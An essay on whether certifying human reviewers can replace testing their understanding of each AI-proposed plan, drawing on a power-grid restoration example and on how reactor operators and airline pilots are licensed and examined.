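# Certifying Competent Reviewers versus Testing Their Understanding of Each AI Plan

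## The question: certify the reviewer, or test understanding of each plan

AI systems increasingly propose actions and let a person decide whether they go ahead. A coding agent writes a command and asks the programmer for permission to run it. A planning tool in an electricity control room recommends a switching sequence, and the engineer on shift accepts or rejects it. A *plan* here is a course of action that an AI system has written and that goes ahead only if a person approves it. The *reviewer* is the person who must approve or reject it.

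Governments and companies have both adopted this arrangement as a safeguard. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems, and Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, note that people in many fields regard human oversight as perhaps their last protection. But Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight, and that users who approve one prompt after another stop looking closely at what they approve. The usual remedy is to ask for approval less often. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), people cannot approve every action in a long chain, and should decide at points chosen according to the risk and reversibility of the action. A single approval may then cover dozens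 of steps.

### What an approval adds

Requiring approval protects people only if reviewers sometimes stop bad plans. A reviewer who would accept a bad plan as readily as a good one provides no more protection than having no reviewer. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, call approval of AI-written work without comprehension "meaningless". *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), a paper on delegating work to AI agents, makes the related point that someone who understands nothing about an output can fully satisfy a rule that requires only a yes or a no. Even a one-word approval can follow real deliberation, if the reasoning is on record and the approver has read it.

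Empty approvals can also cause harm themselves. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing damage but lack the means to do it.

Understanding is one of several things a reviewer needs. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists usable evidence, time to assess it, authority to intervene and a way of changing the outcome. The system must also ask before it takes an irreversible step. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes a request that comes afterward as a notification, which gives the person no control. But a reviewer who has time, evidence and authority still provides no protection if they cannot follow the plan.

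Bodkin and colleagues would have researchers explain what a piece of work does, why it is designed as it is, what it depends on and how it fails. Applied to plans, that gives a workable standard. A reviewer understands a plan if they can say what each step is for and why it comes where it does, and know what has to be true for it to work and what sign would mean "stop".

### Two ways to secure understanding

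*Certification* is an advance finding, valid for a period, that a person is competent for a kind of work. Reactor operators and airline pilots, for example, need a licence, which is certification required by law. A *plan-specific test* checks whether the reviewer understands a plan before approving it. It could be a few questions on a screen, or a request to predict what happens if the fourth step fails.

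| | Certification | Plan-specific test |
|---|---|---|
| What it examines | A person's competence at a kind of work, on cases the examiner chose | One person's grasp of one plan |
| When | Before the reviewer starts the work, with later renewals | After the AI system has written the plan and before approval |
| How often | Once per period of validity | Once per plan, and again if the plan changes |
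| Who pays | Candidate, employer or regulator, for training and examination; the cost spreads over every later plan | Whoever wants the plan carried out, in staff time and delay, every time |
| How long the result holds | Until the certificate expires | Until the plan changes or ends |

The closest thing to a worked-out design for testing people's understanding of particular work is the comprehension audit that Bodkin and colleagues propose for AI laboratories. Independent auditors choose a piece of research, study it, and question the people responsible in a meeting limited to, say, ninety minutes. Those people may use AI tools to find and display their work, but they must answer the questions themselves. The auditors then give a pass, a conditional pass or a fail. A fail halts any release that depends on the work until the team has closed the gap.

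A comprehension audit still falls short of a plan-specific test because it comes after the team has accepted the work and covers only a sample. Bodkin and colleagues calculate that if a quarter of all contributions would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure (1 − 0.75¹⁷ ≈ 0.99). At a failure rate of 5%, the same chance requires 90 audits. Auditing is a sensible way to discover that a laboratory is losing its understanding of the work it accepts, but it doesn't show whether anyone understood a particular piece of work that wasn't audited. Even these audits would be new, since Bodkin and colleagues know of no published scheme for frontier AI that makes demonstrated understanding a condition of continuing.

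### An example: restoring a power grid

NESO (2026), the operator of Britain's electricity system, defines restoration, formerly "black start", as restoring power after a total or partial shutdown of the transmission system. Restoration is difficult because most power stations need outside electricity to start. Operators begin with a unit that can start without it, energise a route of lines from that unit to the next station (a cranking path), and connect customers in blocks so that voltage and frequency stay within limits. The energised area, called an island, grows until the operators can synchronise it with its neighbours.

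Restoring power after a real blackout does not always go as rehearsed. Spain and Portugal lost power just after 12:30 p.m. on 28 April 2025, in what ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, called a first-of-its-kind event. heise's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* reports that some units that should have been able to start without power from the grid failed to do so. Even so, the Spanish operator Red Eléctrica (2025) re-energised every transmission substation by 4 a.m. the next day and restored 99.95% of demand by 7 a.m.

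Software that proposes restoration steps is coming to control rooms. ISON's *System Restoration and Black Start* (2025), a briefing from an international network of system operators, describes a tool that NESO intends to commission. It would recommend which routes to restore and how to grow and join islands. NESO's design is a conventional deterministic calculation, but researchers have gone further by using language models. *An Explainable Agentic AI Framework for Distribution System Load Restoration* (Chowdhury and Li, 2026) uses a team of language-model agents to write candidate plans, choose among them and explain the choice to the operator. It was tested on simulated networks of up to 118 nodes. In *Explainable Post-Disaster Grid Observability Recovery Using Human-Oversight Agentic LLMs* (2026), an optimisation program proposes the steps for recovering the grid's monitoring equipment,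 and a language model only explains them for the operator's review.

Suppose a region has lost power, an AI system proposes a sequence of steps for restoring it, and a certified grid operator must approve this plan before anyone closes a breaker. The plan could take three forms.

In the *routine* version, the plan follows a cranking path that the operator has rehearsed, but a storm has brought down one line and the plan uses a parallel one. North American rules require yearly restoration training for operators, and *Reliability Standard EOP-005-3* lists building cranking paths and synchronising re-energised sections among the training topics. Such a detour is well within the operator's *trained repertoire*, the situations and responses that training and examinations have covered.

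The *recombined* version contains only familiar steps, but arranges them in an unfamiliar way. The plan starts one island from a hydroelectric station and another from a large battery, has the battery take on big blocks of customers early, and joins the two islands soon afterwards. Using the battery early makes sense because, in British trials that the ISON briefing reports, batteries could pick up blocks of load more than five times as large as conventional machines of the same capacity. Joining the islands soon afterwards also makes sense, because conventional generators remain the preferred anchor for larger islands, as their fuel supply is generally less limited. The operator has practised starting the hydro station, balancing with a battery and joining islands, but no drill included the dependence between these steps. If the join slips by an hour or two, the battery may run flat with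 a town connected to it.

The *new-principle* version relies on physics that the operator never learned. *DELIVER* (Ding, 2025), a presentation for the British network company National Grid, describes two ways to energise an island. With conventional generators, operators hold the voltage at 0.6 of its normal level, close the breakers one by one, and then raise the voltage to normal. With a grid-forming inverter (power electronics, for instance at a wind farm, that set voltage and frequency themselves), they can close every breaker in the dead island first and then raise the whole network's voltage from zero.

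The reason lies in the transformers. The magnetic flux in a transformer's core is the time integral of the voltage across it. If full voltage *V* at angular frequency *ω* is applied all at once, the flux starts off-centre by *V*/*ω* and peaks at about twice its normal value, so the core saturates and draws a surge of current. Conventional generators can withstand brief currents of five to seven times their rating (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025, *Accelerated Transformer Energization Sequence for Inverter Based Resources in Black-Start Procedures*), but the semiconductors in an inverter cannot. An inverter can, however, control its voltage from the first instant and limit the surge by raising the voltage gradually. During a very slow rise, though, the protection relays that should disconnect faulty equipment cannot detect faults. An operator trained only on conventional generators might mistake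 the gradual rise for an error and reject a sound plan, or might trust the system and approve the plan without knowing to ask what protects the lines while the voltage rises.

The recombined and new-principle versions are both *novel plans*. They fall outside the reviewer's trained repertoire because the combination of steps, the method or the underlying principle is new to the reviewer.

### Understanding a plan and the plan's being good

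Understanding a plan enables a reviewer to object to it, but doesn't guarantee that the reviewer will judge it correctly. An operator can understand every detail of a plan and still approve a bad one, for example because the demand forecast was wrong or because the operator misjudged which customers should come first. A plan can also be sound even if nobody in the control room understands it.

Engineers can also check a plan without anyone understanding it. Chowdhury and Li run every candidate plan through a power-flow calculation, and their software rejects steps that push voltages or line loadings past their limits. The North American standard likewise has separate requirements for verifying restoration plans and training operators. Grid companies must verify at least every five years that their plan works, through simulation, testing or analysis of real events.

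The calculation cannot replace the reviewer's understanding, because it covers only what its designers put into it. Chowdhury and Li's checks concern voltage, line loading and whether the calculation converges, so they would not reveal that relays cannot detect faults during a slow voltage rise. The checklist in Ding's project does include protection, so a better checker could catch this hazard, but somebody first had to know that it belonged on the list. Human review also has limits. A person who approves a plan in outline cannot catch an error in the details of a single command, while a machine check often can.

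### The substitution argument

The strongest motive for skipping plan-specific tests is lack of time. Under *System Restoration Coordination* (2019), when a North American grid company submits a restoration plan in ordinary conditions, the regional coordinator has 30 days to approve or disapprove it with stated reasons. If an AI system writes a plan during a blackout, the reviewer may have only minutes. A ninety-minute oral examination would have taken about a twelfth of the time Spain needed to restore power. Plans can also change during restoration. Chowdhury and Li's system carries out only the first action of its chosen plan, then reassesses the grid and replans, so a test tied to the exact sequence could be out of date after one switch.

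Certification has none of these costs during the emergency, because the operator paid them years before. Hence the *substitution argument*, which holds that certification makes plan-specific tests unnecessary. It needs four premises:

- *Coverage*: the plan belongs to the kind of work that the certifying examination examined.
- *Prediction*: people who pass the examination generally understand the individual case.
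- *Self-knowledge*: a competent reviewer notices when a plan exceeds their understanding, and stops.
- *Use*: the reviewer actually applies that competence to this plan.

If all four hold, a plan-specific test has nothing left to find. The reviewer understands nearly every plan and halts the few exceptions.

Some invented figures show how the premises combine. Let *p* be the share of plans that a certified operator understands, and *s* the share of the remainder that the operator recognises as too difficult and stops. The operator then approves a share (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*) of plans without understanding them. With *p* at 95% and *s* at 80%, that is one plan in a hundred; if the operator never notices being lost, it is five. Excellent self-knowledge could even make up for poor prediction, but many plans would be halted and the blackout would last longer. Coverage determines whether a value of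 *p* measured on examination cases applies to the plan on the screen. No other premise can make up for a lack of use, because an operator who has stopped reading the plans approves them without understanding, even if able to understand 95% of them.

In the grid plan, people could disagree about whether a certificate in restoration covers a rise from zero volts, since the subject is restoration but the method was not in the syllabus. They could also disagree about whether an operator who has mastered every step of the recombined plan would see what happens when the join comes late, or even sense that there is something to look for. These are questions of fact, and each premise needs its own evidence: licensing rules and how they handle unforeseen events for coverage, the measurement of competence for prediction, experiments on how well people judge their own understanding for self-knowledge,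 and studies of experts working alongside AI for use.

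## How reactor operators and airline pilots are licensed

Whether a certificate covers a given plan depends on how the certifier designed the examination. The nuclear power and aviation industries have had decades to develop their examinations, and both base them on a list of what the job involves.

In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses control-room staff under Part 55 of its regulations, either as reactor operators, who work the controls, or as senior reactor operators, who supervise them. The NRC's *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors* (NUREG-1021) sets out how to write, give and grade their examinations. The current version, Revision 12, has applied since March 2022.

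### From a list of tasks to a written paper

Specialists first break the job down into tasks, and the tasks into the knowledge and abilities they require. The NRC publishes the results as catalogues for different reactor types. They cover equipment, such as how valves, breakers and sensors behave, and theory, such as which fission products absorb neutrons and so slow the reaction.

Exam writers draw entries from the catalogue by a random and systematic procedure and write a multiple-choice question for each. According to the NRC's *Examination Schedule and Results*, a reactor operator answers 75 questions and needs 80% to pass. A senior candidate answers 25 more, and needs 80% overall and at least 70% on the extra 25. The time limits are six hours for reactor operators and nine for senior candidates. Between 38 and 45 of the 75 questions must require comprehension or analysis, and no more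 than three quarters of an exam may come from an existing question bank. Questions that are trivially easy or extremely hard count as unsatisfactory.

A random sample of 75 questions estimates how much of a far longer catalogue a candidate knows, with some error. If each question were drawn independently, a candidate who knew 90% of the catalogue would almost never score below 80% and fail, while one who knew only 75% would still pass about one time in five. The score doesn't measure knowledge of anything outside the catalogue.

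Sampling also works only if candidates cannot predict what will be on the examination. This takes some care because the plants write most of the examinations themselves, about 93% in fiscal 2016 by the NRC's count. The federal rule, which FindLaw reproduces, lets plants write them if they follow NUREG-1021 and the NRC approves the result. Staff who know what is in an examination may not coach the candidates or even tell them that one test will not overlap with another. The NRC's *Operator Licensing Program Feedback* also explains why plants may not give the same tasks to a second group the following day, even if the first group signs a confidentiality agreement.

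### The walk-through and the simulator check

The NRC's own examiners give the operating test, which has two parts. In the walk-through, an examiner takes one candidate at a time through 15 tasks, or 10 if a reactor operator is moving up to a senior licence. Most tasks take place in the control room or a simulator. The rest take place in the plant, where the candidate simulates each action without performing it. To simulate closing a valve, for example, the candidate must describe turning the handwheel clockwise and watching the stem move inward until it resists. Pointing at the valve and saying it is closed earns no credit.

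Some of these tasks have a time limit, and some require an alternative method that the plant's procedures prescribe. Candidates may use the reference material normally available to operators, but they must know certain settings and the first actions in an emergency from memory. The examiner can ask follow-up questions, and the answers must show that the candidate understands both the system and the sequence of steps. This comes close to a plan-specific test, except that the examination team chose the task in advance and already knew the right answer.

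The second part is a *simulator check*, in which an examiner grades how the candidate handles staged events in a simulator. Up to three candidates form a crew. They get a handover briefing and five to ten minutes to look around, then run the simulated plant for an hour or an hour and a half while the simulator's operator introduces faults on the examiner's cue. Each candidate normally goes through two or three scenarios. The examiners compare the candidates' actions with a prepared list of expected actions, and ask most of their questions after the simulator has stopped.

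Examiners grade each reactor operator candidate on separate competencies, including diagnosing events, following procedures, operating the controls and communicating. Senior candidates must also direct the crew and apply the plant's operating limits. A mistake still counts against the candidate who started to make it, even if a colleague catches it. If a candidate notices a colleague's mistake and lets it pass, the examiner may assume the candidate agreed with it.

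Certain actions count as critical tasks, and each needs a limit that separates success from failure. An instruction to start a pump if the pressure falls below 1,400 pounds per square inch does not set an adequate limit, because an operator who waited until the pressure reached zero would still have complied. Setting such limits is difficult. The NRC's *NUREG-1021 Revision 12 Effectiveness Review* (2024) describes an audit of 14 operating tests that found two critical tasks nobody could have failed. In one, the crew had to finish the task before completing a certain step, but the scenario prevented them from completing that step until they had done the task. Three of the tests had time limits with no evident basis, and in two cases the only recorded justification was that management had agreed.

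### What Three Mile Island changed

The simulator check owes much of its importance to the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. The instruments showed a high water level in the pressuriser, the tank that controls the cooling system's pressure, and the operators had been trained above all not to let that tank fill up. So they cut back the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water, and about half of the reactor core melted.

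The operators at Three Mile Island were licensed, and John Kemeny's presidential commission found that the plant's training programme met the NRC's standard and that its candidates had scored above the national average in the NRC's examinations. The commission thought the training may have been good enough for normal operation but paid too little attention to serious accidents. The simulator the operators practised on was not programmed to reproduce the conditions they faced on the morning of the accident.

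In 1980 the NRC raised the pass mark from 70% to 80%, added heat transfer and fluid flow to the written exam, and began making simulator tests a regular part of the examination. It also required an adviser with engineering training on each shift. Plants rewrote their emergency procedures around symptoms, so a crew could restore cooling without first working out which component had failed. The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose academy sets training standards.

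These reforms repaired the examination after an accident exposed what was missing from it. Before the accident, high scores did not reveal the gap in candidates' training, because the examination had the same gap.

### Pass rates and a disputed licence

Nearly everyone who takes the examination today passes. The NRC reports an overall pass rate of 97.1% over 82 examinations between April 2022 and June 2024, with 97.5% on the written paper and 99.7% on the operating test. The NRC's *Operator Licensing Examination Performance Trends between Fiscal Years 2013 - 2022* counts 6,769 passes and 449 failures since 2007, a slightly lower pass rate of about 94%. The written paper accounted for 345 of the failures.

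Plants screen out weaker candidates before the NRC's examination, so high pass rates do not mean that the standard is low. *Commendable Effort* (Lochbaum, 2015) describes a class of 20 at the Vogtle plant in Georgia that prepared full-time for nearly two years. Only ten of them reached the examination. A test that 99.7% of candidates pass rarely changes who gets a licence. Most of the selection happens during the plant's own training, so a scheme that copied only the examination would leave out most of the selection.

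The Vogtle class also produced a dispute over how examiners grade. Six of the ten candidates passed the operating test and failed the written paper. Candidates with that result can ask to keep the pass and retake only the written paper, and five of the six did so. The NRC discouraged the plant from requesting this for the sixth, Charlissa Smith, so she retook both parts. This time she passed the written paper and failed the operating test.

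The NRC turned down her appeal, and she took the case to its licensing board. After a two-day hearing, three board members ruled in March 2014 that the staff had graded her more strictly than her classmates. She would have passed if she had been graded as they were. The board ordered the NRC to issue the licence.

The same simulator performance thus counted as a failure under one way of scoring and a pass under another, even though the examiners worked from a detailed rulebook. The NRC set up a review team and adopted 22 of its 23 recommendations, which covered matters such as consistent grading and the handling of appeals. Hearings remain very rare. In 2024 the NRC identified only this one in ten years, although candidates were requesting about five administrative reviews a year.

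### One plant, for a limited time

The licence allows a person to operate only a particular plant, which is sensible because equipment varies between plants. One examination the NRC looked into included a stock question about what a thermocouple (a temperature sensor) displays when its circuit breaks. The question assumed a simple circuit from a training guide, but the plant's thermocouples had a more complex circuit and responded differently, so the textbook answer was wrong there.

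Under Part 55, a licence lasts six years. Throughout that time, operators take part in a requalification programme, with an operating test every year and a comprehensive written examination in each cycle of up to two years. An operator who works fewer than seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts in a quarter must spend at least 40 hours on shift under supervision before returning to licensed duties. The plants run most of the requalification tests. When the NRC conducts one, the operator does five walk-through tasks and normally two simulator scenarios of about an hour each.

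Little in this system changed during 2025 and 2026, though larger changes may follow. Anderson (2026), in *Operator Licensing Program Office Update*, reports that the NRC will keep collecting data on Revision 12 through 2027. The agency is also dropping the requirement that each regional office write at least one examination a year. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Reactor Operator Licensing Examination Process* judged the process effective and reliable but found gaps in the guidance, and the staff aim to publish a draft revision by June 2028. Part 55 may change sooner. An executive order of May 2025 told the NRC to rewrite its regulations wholesale, and in March 2026 the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* listed a proposal affecting Part 55 for publication that June.

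### Airline pilots

Pilots, too, qualify on a particular machine. In the United States, the captain of any jet, or of any aircraft heavier than 12,500 pounds, needs a type rating for that model on top of a general pilot's certificate. Candidates take a course on the aircraft, then an oral examination on its systems and a practical test, usually in a full-flight simulator. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) publishes a tolerance for nearly everything the examiner grades. In a steep turn, for example, the candidate must stay within 100 feet of the starting altitude and 10 knots of the starting speed.

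A type rating is more portable than a reactor licence because aircraft of one model resemble each other more than reactors do. A pilot rated for the Airbus A320 can move to another airline that flies it without getting a new rating, but will need that airline's own training.

Captains return to the simulator at least twice a year. Traditional US rules require a proficiency check every twelve months and, in between, either a second check or simulator training. An appendix to the regulations prescribes the manoeuvres, which include an engine failure during take-off, a rejected take-off, instrument approaches with and without all engines, a missed approach, approaches to a stall and landings in a crosswind. A pilot who fails one of them may get extra training during the check and try again, but cannot fly passengers until the check is complete. An inspector or senior pilot also observes each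 captain on a regular flight once a year, so the checks cover ordinary work as well as staged emergencies.

A well-known weakness of a fixed list is that pilots who meet the same engine failure at the same point of the take-off every six months come to expect it. Experiments have tested how well airline crews carry out such practised responses when the event surprises them. Since 1990 the FAA has offered airlines an alternative, the Advanced Qualification Program. An airline in the programme bases its training and tests on an analysis of its own pilots' tasks, and has each crew fly a complete simulated flight in which problems develop as they would on a real one.

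The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, published a manual for evidence-based pilot training in 2013. The designers of the training used accident reports and flight recorder data to choose what pilots should practise. Instructors grade general competencies, such as situational awareness, workload management and problem solving, across scenarios that vary from one session to the next. European rules adopted in 2020 let airlines use this approach instead of the traditional checks.

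The manual justifies the change by arguing that nobody can foresee every accident, so training should build abilities that carry over to unexpected events. This is the most ambitious claim that either industry makes for its certificates. If it holds, a certificate could cover more than the events on the list. The programmes still keep some of the list, since evidence-based training sets aside time for practising individual manoeuvres.

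### Examinations for new reactor designs

A regulator cannot use an old examination for a new kind of job. The NRC has recently faced this problem because several companies want to build reactors that use coolants other than water and need far fewer staff. Part 53, an optional set of rules meant for such plants, took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*.

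The NRC's *Operator Licensing Programs* (2026), guidance for the staff who will assess applications, explains why NUREG-1021 is not suited to new plants. NUREG-1021's methods are based on the tasks people perform at today's large water-cooled reactors. Operators at the new plants will have different tasks and so need different knowledge, and the best way to test that knowledge may also differ. The guidance therefore describes how a company should build its own examination instead of providing one.

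The company first analyses the tasks of the people who will run its design and lists the knowledge, skills and abilities those tasks require. Experts can then rate each task for frequency, difficulty, importance and risk, typically on a five- or seven-point scale, to help decide what the examination must include. Next, the company matches every item on the list to a form of test. A written paper suits factual knowledge, for instance, while some skills show only in a simulator or on the job. A specialist in training, psychology or human factors must confirm that each method fits. The company must update the list as equipment and procedures change.

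Two of the requirements directly concern coverage. First, operators must learn the theory behind their particular design, including reactor physics, thermodynamics and chemistry where they apply, because they will need it to diagnose events. The NRC evidently does not consider a list of drilled responses enough. Second, the company must document any knowledge that none of its tests covers. Such a record lets a certifier state what the certificate does not cover, but only for gaps that somebody has noticed, because experts cannot rate the frequency or difficulty of a task they have not thought of.

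Part 53 also makes the kind of licence depend on how much the plant relies on people. In *Operator licensing*, from the online federal regulations (eCFR), individual licences apply to what it calls interaction-dependent-mitigation facilities, roughly those where limiting an accident depends on human action. Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) explains that plants that can limit an accident without human action may use generally licensed operators instead. These operators still take examinations, but the NRC expects Part 53 examinations in general to be narrower, because safety will depend less on what the staff do.

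Someone has to describe a job before anyone can be licensed to do it. A grid company that wanted to restore power from inverters could likewise analyse the new method, add to its list of what operators must know that relays may miss faults while the voltage rises slowly, and examine its operators before they had to use the method. This is a sensible way to introduce a technique the company has chosen in advance, but it does not help when an AI system first proposes the technique during a blackout. Even for existing reactors, work on an examination can begin 18 months before the candidates sit it.

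### What surrounds the licence

Both industries rely on written procedures as well as licensed people. Reactor crews follow procedures for normal running, faults and emergencies, and the NRC defines a deficiency in the operating test by comparing performance with an established standard such as a procedure. Pilots use checklists for routine phases of flight and for most foreseeable failures. The licensed person often has to recognise which procedure applies and carry it out correctly, and only occasionally has to invent a course of action.

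Operating limits narrow the job further. A reactor's technical specifications state which equipment must work and how long the plant may run without it. If certain measurements leave the safe range, automatic systems shut the reactor down even if the operator disagrees. An aircraft has limits on speed, weight and altitude, and a list of equipment that may be out of order at departure. Captains need a separate qualification to fly to some airports. These limits keep operators close to the conditions their examinations covered, which makes the coverage premise much easier to satisfy.

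Colleagues provide another safeguard. Reactor operators check each other's actions before they touch important controls, and a senior operator oversees them. In an airliner, one pilot flies while the other monitors. During the walk-through examination, the NRC's examiners refuse to stand in for the colleague who would check the candidate's actions, because they want to see what the candidate can do alone. In the simulator, crew members may check one another, although a corrected mistake still counts. The NRC evidently wants both competent individuals and a crew that catches their errors.

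Operators and pilots also find out quickly whether an action has worked, because the pressure changes, an alarm clears or the aircraft turns. NUREG-1021 allows for this in grading the walk-through. A candidate who misses a critical step but performs it correctly before doing any damage can still pass the task. The person who approves a plan has less chance to correct a mistake. In the recombined grid plan, the battery might run flat an hour or more after the operator had approved the whole sequence, and nothing on the screen would suggest a mistake until then.

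The good safety record of licensed crews is therefore evidence for the whole system of licences, procedures and limits, and it is hard to tell how much of that record is due to the licence. A company that certified its reviewers but let an AI system write plans without comparable procedures and limits would have adopted only part of what makes reactors and airliners safe.

Both regimes also differ from certifying plan reviewers because they license people to operate a system, and examine them mainly by having them operate it. Judging someone else's plan plays a smaller but not negligible role. Senior reactor operators direct their crews, and their walk-through can include checking paperwork that someone else has filled in. An airline captain's work is closer still to a reviewer's. Before a US airline flight, a dispatcher on the ground prepares a release that covers the route, fuel and weather,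 and the captain may sign it only if both believe the flight can be made safely. But the manoeuvres prescribed for the captain's proficiency check do not include finding the fault in a bad release.

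## What a licence covers when a plan or event is new

A licence usually names a category, such as one reactor, one type of aircraft or the practice of medicine. Its holder may legally do anything in that category, but examiners check only part of it, because they can choose only from tasks that somebody has already listed. The difference matters when something in the category is missing from the list. For instance, all three versions of the grid plan count as restoration, but a certified operator has practised only the first.

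The coverage premise concerns what a licence holder is able to do, regardless of what the licence legally covers. Testing it requires a way to measure how new a plan is, and evidence of how licensed people perform as events differ more from what they practised.

### Following rules and reasoning from a model

In a 1983 paper, Jens Rasmussen, an engineer who studied control-room operators at Denmark's Risø laboratory, distinguished three levels of behaviour. *Skill-based* behaviour runs without conscious attention, like steering a car round a bend. In *rule-based* behaviour, a person recognises a situation and applies a rule they already have, such as starting a pump when the pressure falls below a set value. *Knowledge-based* behaviour is needed when no rule fits. The person has to set a goal, work out what each possible action would do and choose one. To do this they use a mental model,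 an internal picture of the system's parts and how they affect each other.

Knowledge-based reasoning is slow and only as good as the mental model behind it. Rule-based behaviour is fast, but the cue that triggers a rule doesn't show whether the reason for the rule still holds. The operators at Three Mile Island acted on the high water level in the pressuriser when the reason for their rule no longer held.

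In 1986, the Japanese psychologists Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki drew a related distinction between *routine experts* and *adaptive experts*. Routine experts solve familiar problems quickly and accurately. Hatano had studied abacus users, who can calculate very quickly without needing to know why the method works. Adaptive experts also understand why their procedures work, so they can change them or invent new ones when the problem changes.

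Routine and adaptive experts would both pass an examination made up of familiar tasks. Only an unfamiliar task can distinguish them, and it stops being unfamiliar once instructors start teaching it. The theory questions in the reactor operators' written examination are meant to test the understanding behind the procedures, but a candidate can know the theory of heat transfer and still not think of it when a gauge gives an odd reading.

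### Three degrees of novelty

Applied to the grid plan, these distinctions give three degrees of novelty.

| Version of the plan | Has the operator practised each step? | Has the operator practised how the steps depend on each other? | Does the operator know the physics involved? | What approval requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Yes | Yes | Yes | Recognising which rule applies |
| Recombined | Yes | No | Yes | Reasoning from a sound mental model |
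| New-principle | No | No | No | Learning something first, or asking someone who knows it |

In the recombined version, the operator knows enough to find the weak point. Suppose the battery holds 100 megawatt-hours and the town connected to it draws 40 megawatts, so the battery lasts two and a half hours. If the plan joins the two islands after an hour and a half, a delay of more than an hour will black out the town again. The arithmetic is easy, but no drill has taught the operator to think of doing it, because in the drills somebody else had already made sure that the battery would last.

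Someone who compared this plan with the training syllabus step by step would find nothing missing. A longer syllabus could not solve the problem, because an operator who has mastered 20 operations could meet 190 pairs of them and 1,140 groups of three, before counting the order in which they occur. Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022), in *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, make the same point about advanced aircraft, which can be in too many different states for each to have a checklist, so pilots will sometimes have to work out a response themselves.

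The new-principle version is worse, because a reviewer who reasons carefully from a mental model of conventional generators will reach the wrong answer. The reviewer needs a fact about inverters that they cannot work out by reasoning alone.

How new a plan seems also depends on the reader. An engineer who has spent years energising wind farms would find the slow rise from zero volts ordinary but might struggle to follow the work at the hydroelectric station. Two operators with the same certificate can differ in this way if they trained in different decades or at different companies, so you can't tell what a certificate covers from its title alone.

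### Familiar emergencies at unexpected moments

Even in emergencies people have trained for, their performance depends on whether they recognise what is happening. Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, tested this by putting 18 active Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and giving them emergencies that airline training regularly includes. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* lists these as an aerodynamic stall (a loss of lift when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle), wind shear close to the ground, and an engine failure on take-off.

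*How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), an announcement from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, reports that all 18 pilots responded correctly to every emergency when it was presented the way they had practised it. Casner's team then presented the same emergencies in circumstances that training seldom includes, and the pilots often struggled or made critical errors. They took longer to respond, and their responses varied much more from pilot to pilot.

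The pilots knew the procedures, since they carried them out perfectly in the first version. In Rasmussen's terms, they had the rule but missed the cue for applying it. Geven attributes this to ordinary drills, which leave out recognition. A pilot who knows that the next exercise is an engine failure practises dealing with one, but not telling it apart from other problems.

Casner's team did not report checking whether the pilots in its experiment were surprised. Dutch researchers did check, in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (2017). They briefed 20 airline pilots on the recommended procedure for recovering from a stall and had them practise eight recoveries from stalls and dangerous attitudes. The pilots repeated the last exercise until they got it right, which took two or three attempts on average.

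Each pilot then went through the same further stall twice, once announced and once as a surprise, with half getting the surprise version first. In the announced version, the pilots knew that the aircraft would stall as it passed a landmark. In the surprise version, the researchers told them to expect illusions of orientation, then had them look down at a sickness scale beside the throttle just as the stall began. In both versions, the same sudden tailwind cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds.

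The pilots had significantly more trouble following the procedure in the surprise version, although they had practised the procedure within the hour. Looking away from the instruments may explain some of this. The procedure and the pilots were the same, so the difference came from what the pilots were expecting and attending to.

A reviewer might likewise miss a familiar hazard in an unexpected place. An operator who would immediately spot an overloaded line in a drill about overloaded lines might miss one at step 31 of a plan whose first thirty steps were sound. If candidates know which hazard an examination covers, it tests only the easier task of spotting a hazard they expect.

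### Familiar faults in a new combination

The best evidence on recombined events comes from a research laboratory in Halden, Norway, that has a full simulator of a nuclear control room. In late 2006, 14 crews from a Swedish plant each went through four simulated accidents there. Each crew had three licensed operators: a shift supervisor, a reactor operator and an assistant. They first had about eight hours to get used to the simulator, which has screens where their own control room has panels. As Forester, Dang and colleagues explain in *Conclusions on Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Methods*, the study tested how well various methods predicted human error, so the laboratory needed an easy and a difficult version of each accident.

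One of the accidents was a burst tube in a steam generator. In this type of reactor, hot radioactive water flows through thin tubes and boils clean water on the outside. If a tube bursts, radioactive water leaks into the steam system and may escape from the plant. The crew has to work out which steam generator is leaking and isolate it. These crews practised this response at their home plant about twice a year.

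In the basic version, radiation alarms went off almost immediately, and 13 of the 14 crews isolated the right steam generator within the 20 minutes allowed. In the complex version, a large steam pipe broke at nearly the same moment. The reactor shut down, valves in the steam pipes closed automatically, and the experimenters disabled the remaining radiation indicators. Seven crews missed the 25-minute limit for this version.

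Most of the crews told the researchers that they had trained for every event in the complex version, though not necessarily in that combination. The complex version therefore closely resembles the recombined grid plan.

In *Extracting Human Reliability Information from Data Collected at Different Simulators* (Massaiu, 2014), crews took an average of 15 minutes and 32 seconds to isolate the leak in the basic version and 26 minutes and 54 seconds in the complex one. They started the procedure for a burst tube after about 10 minutes in the basic version and 21 in the complex one, and from then on the complex version took only about a minute longer. In the complex version, the crews still knew how to deal with a burst tube, but they took much longer to find out that they had one.

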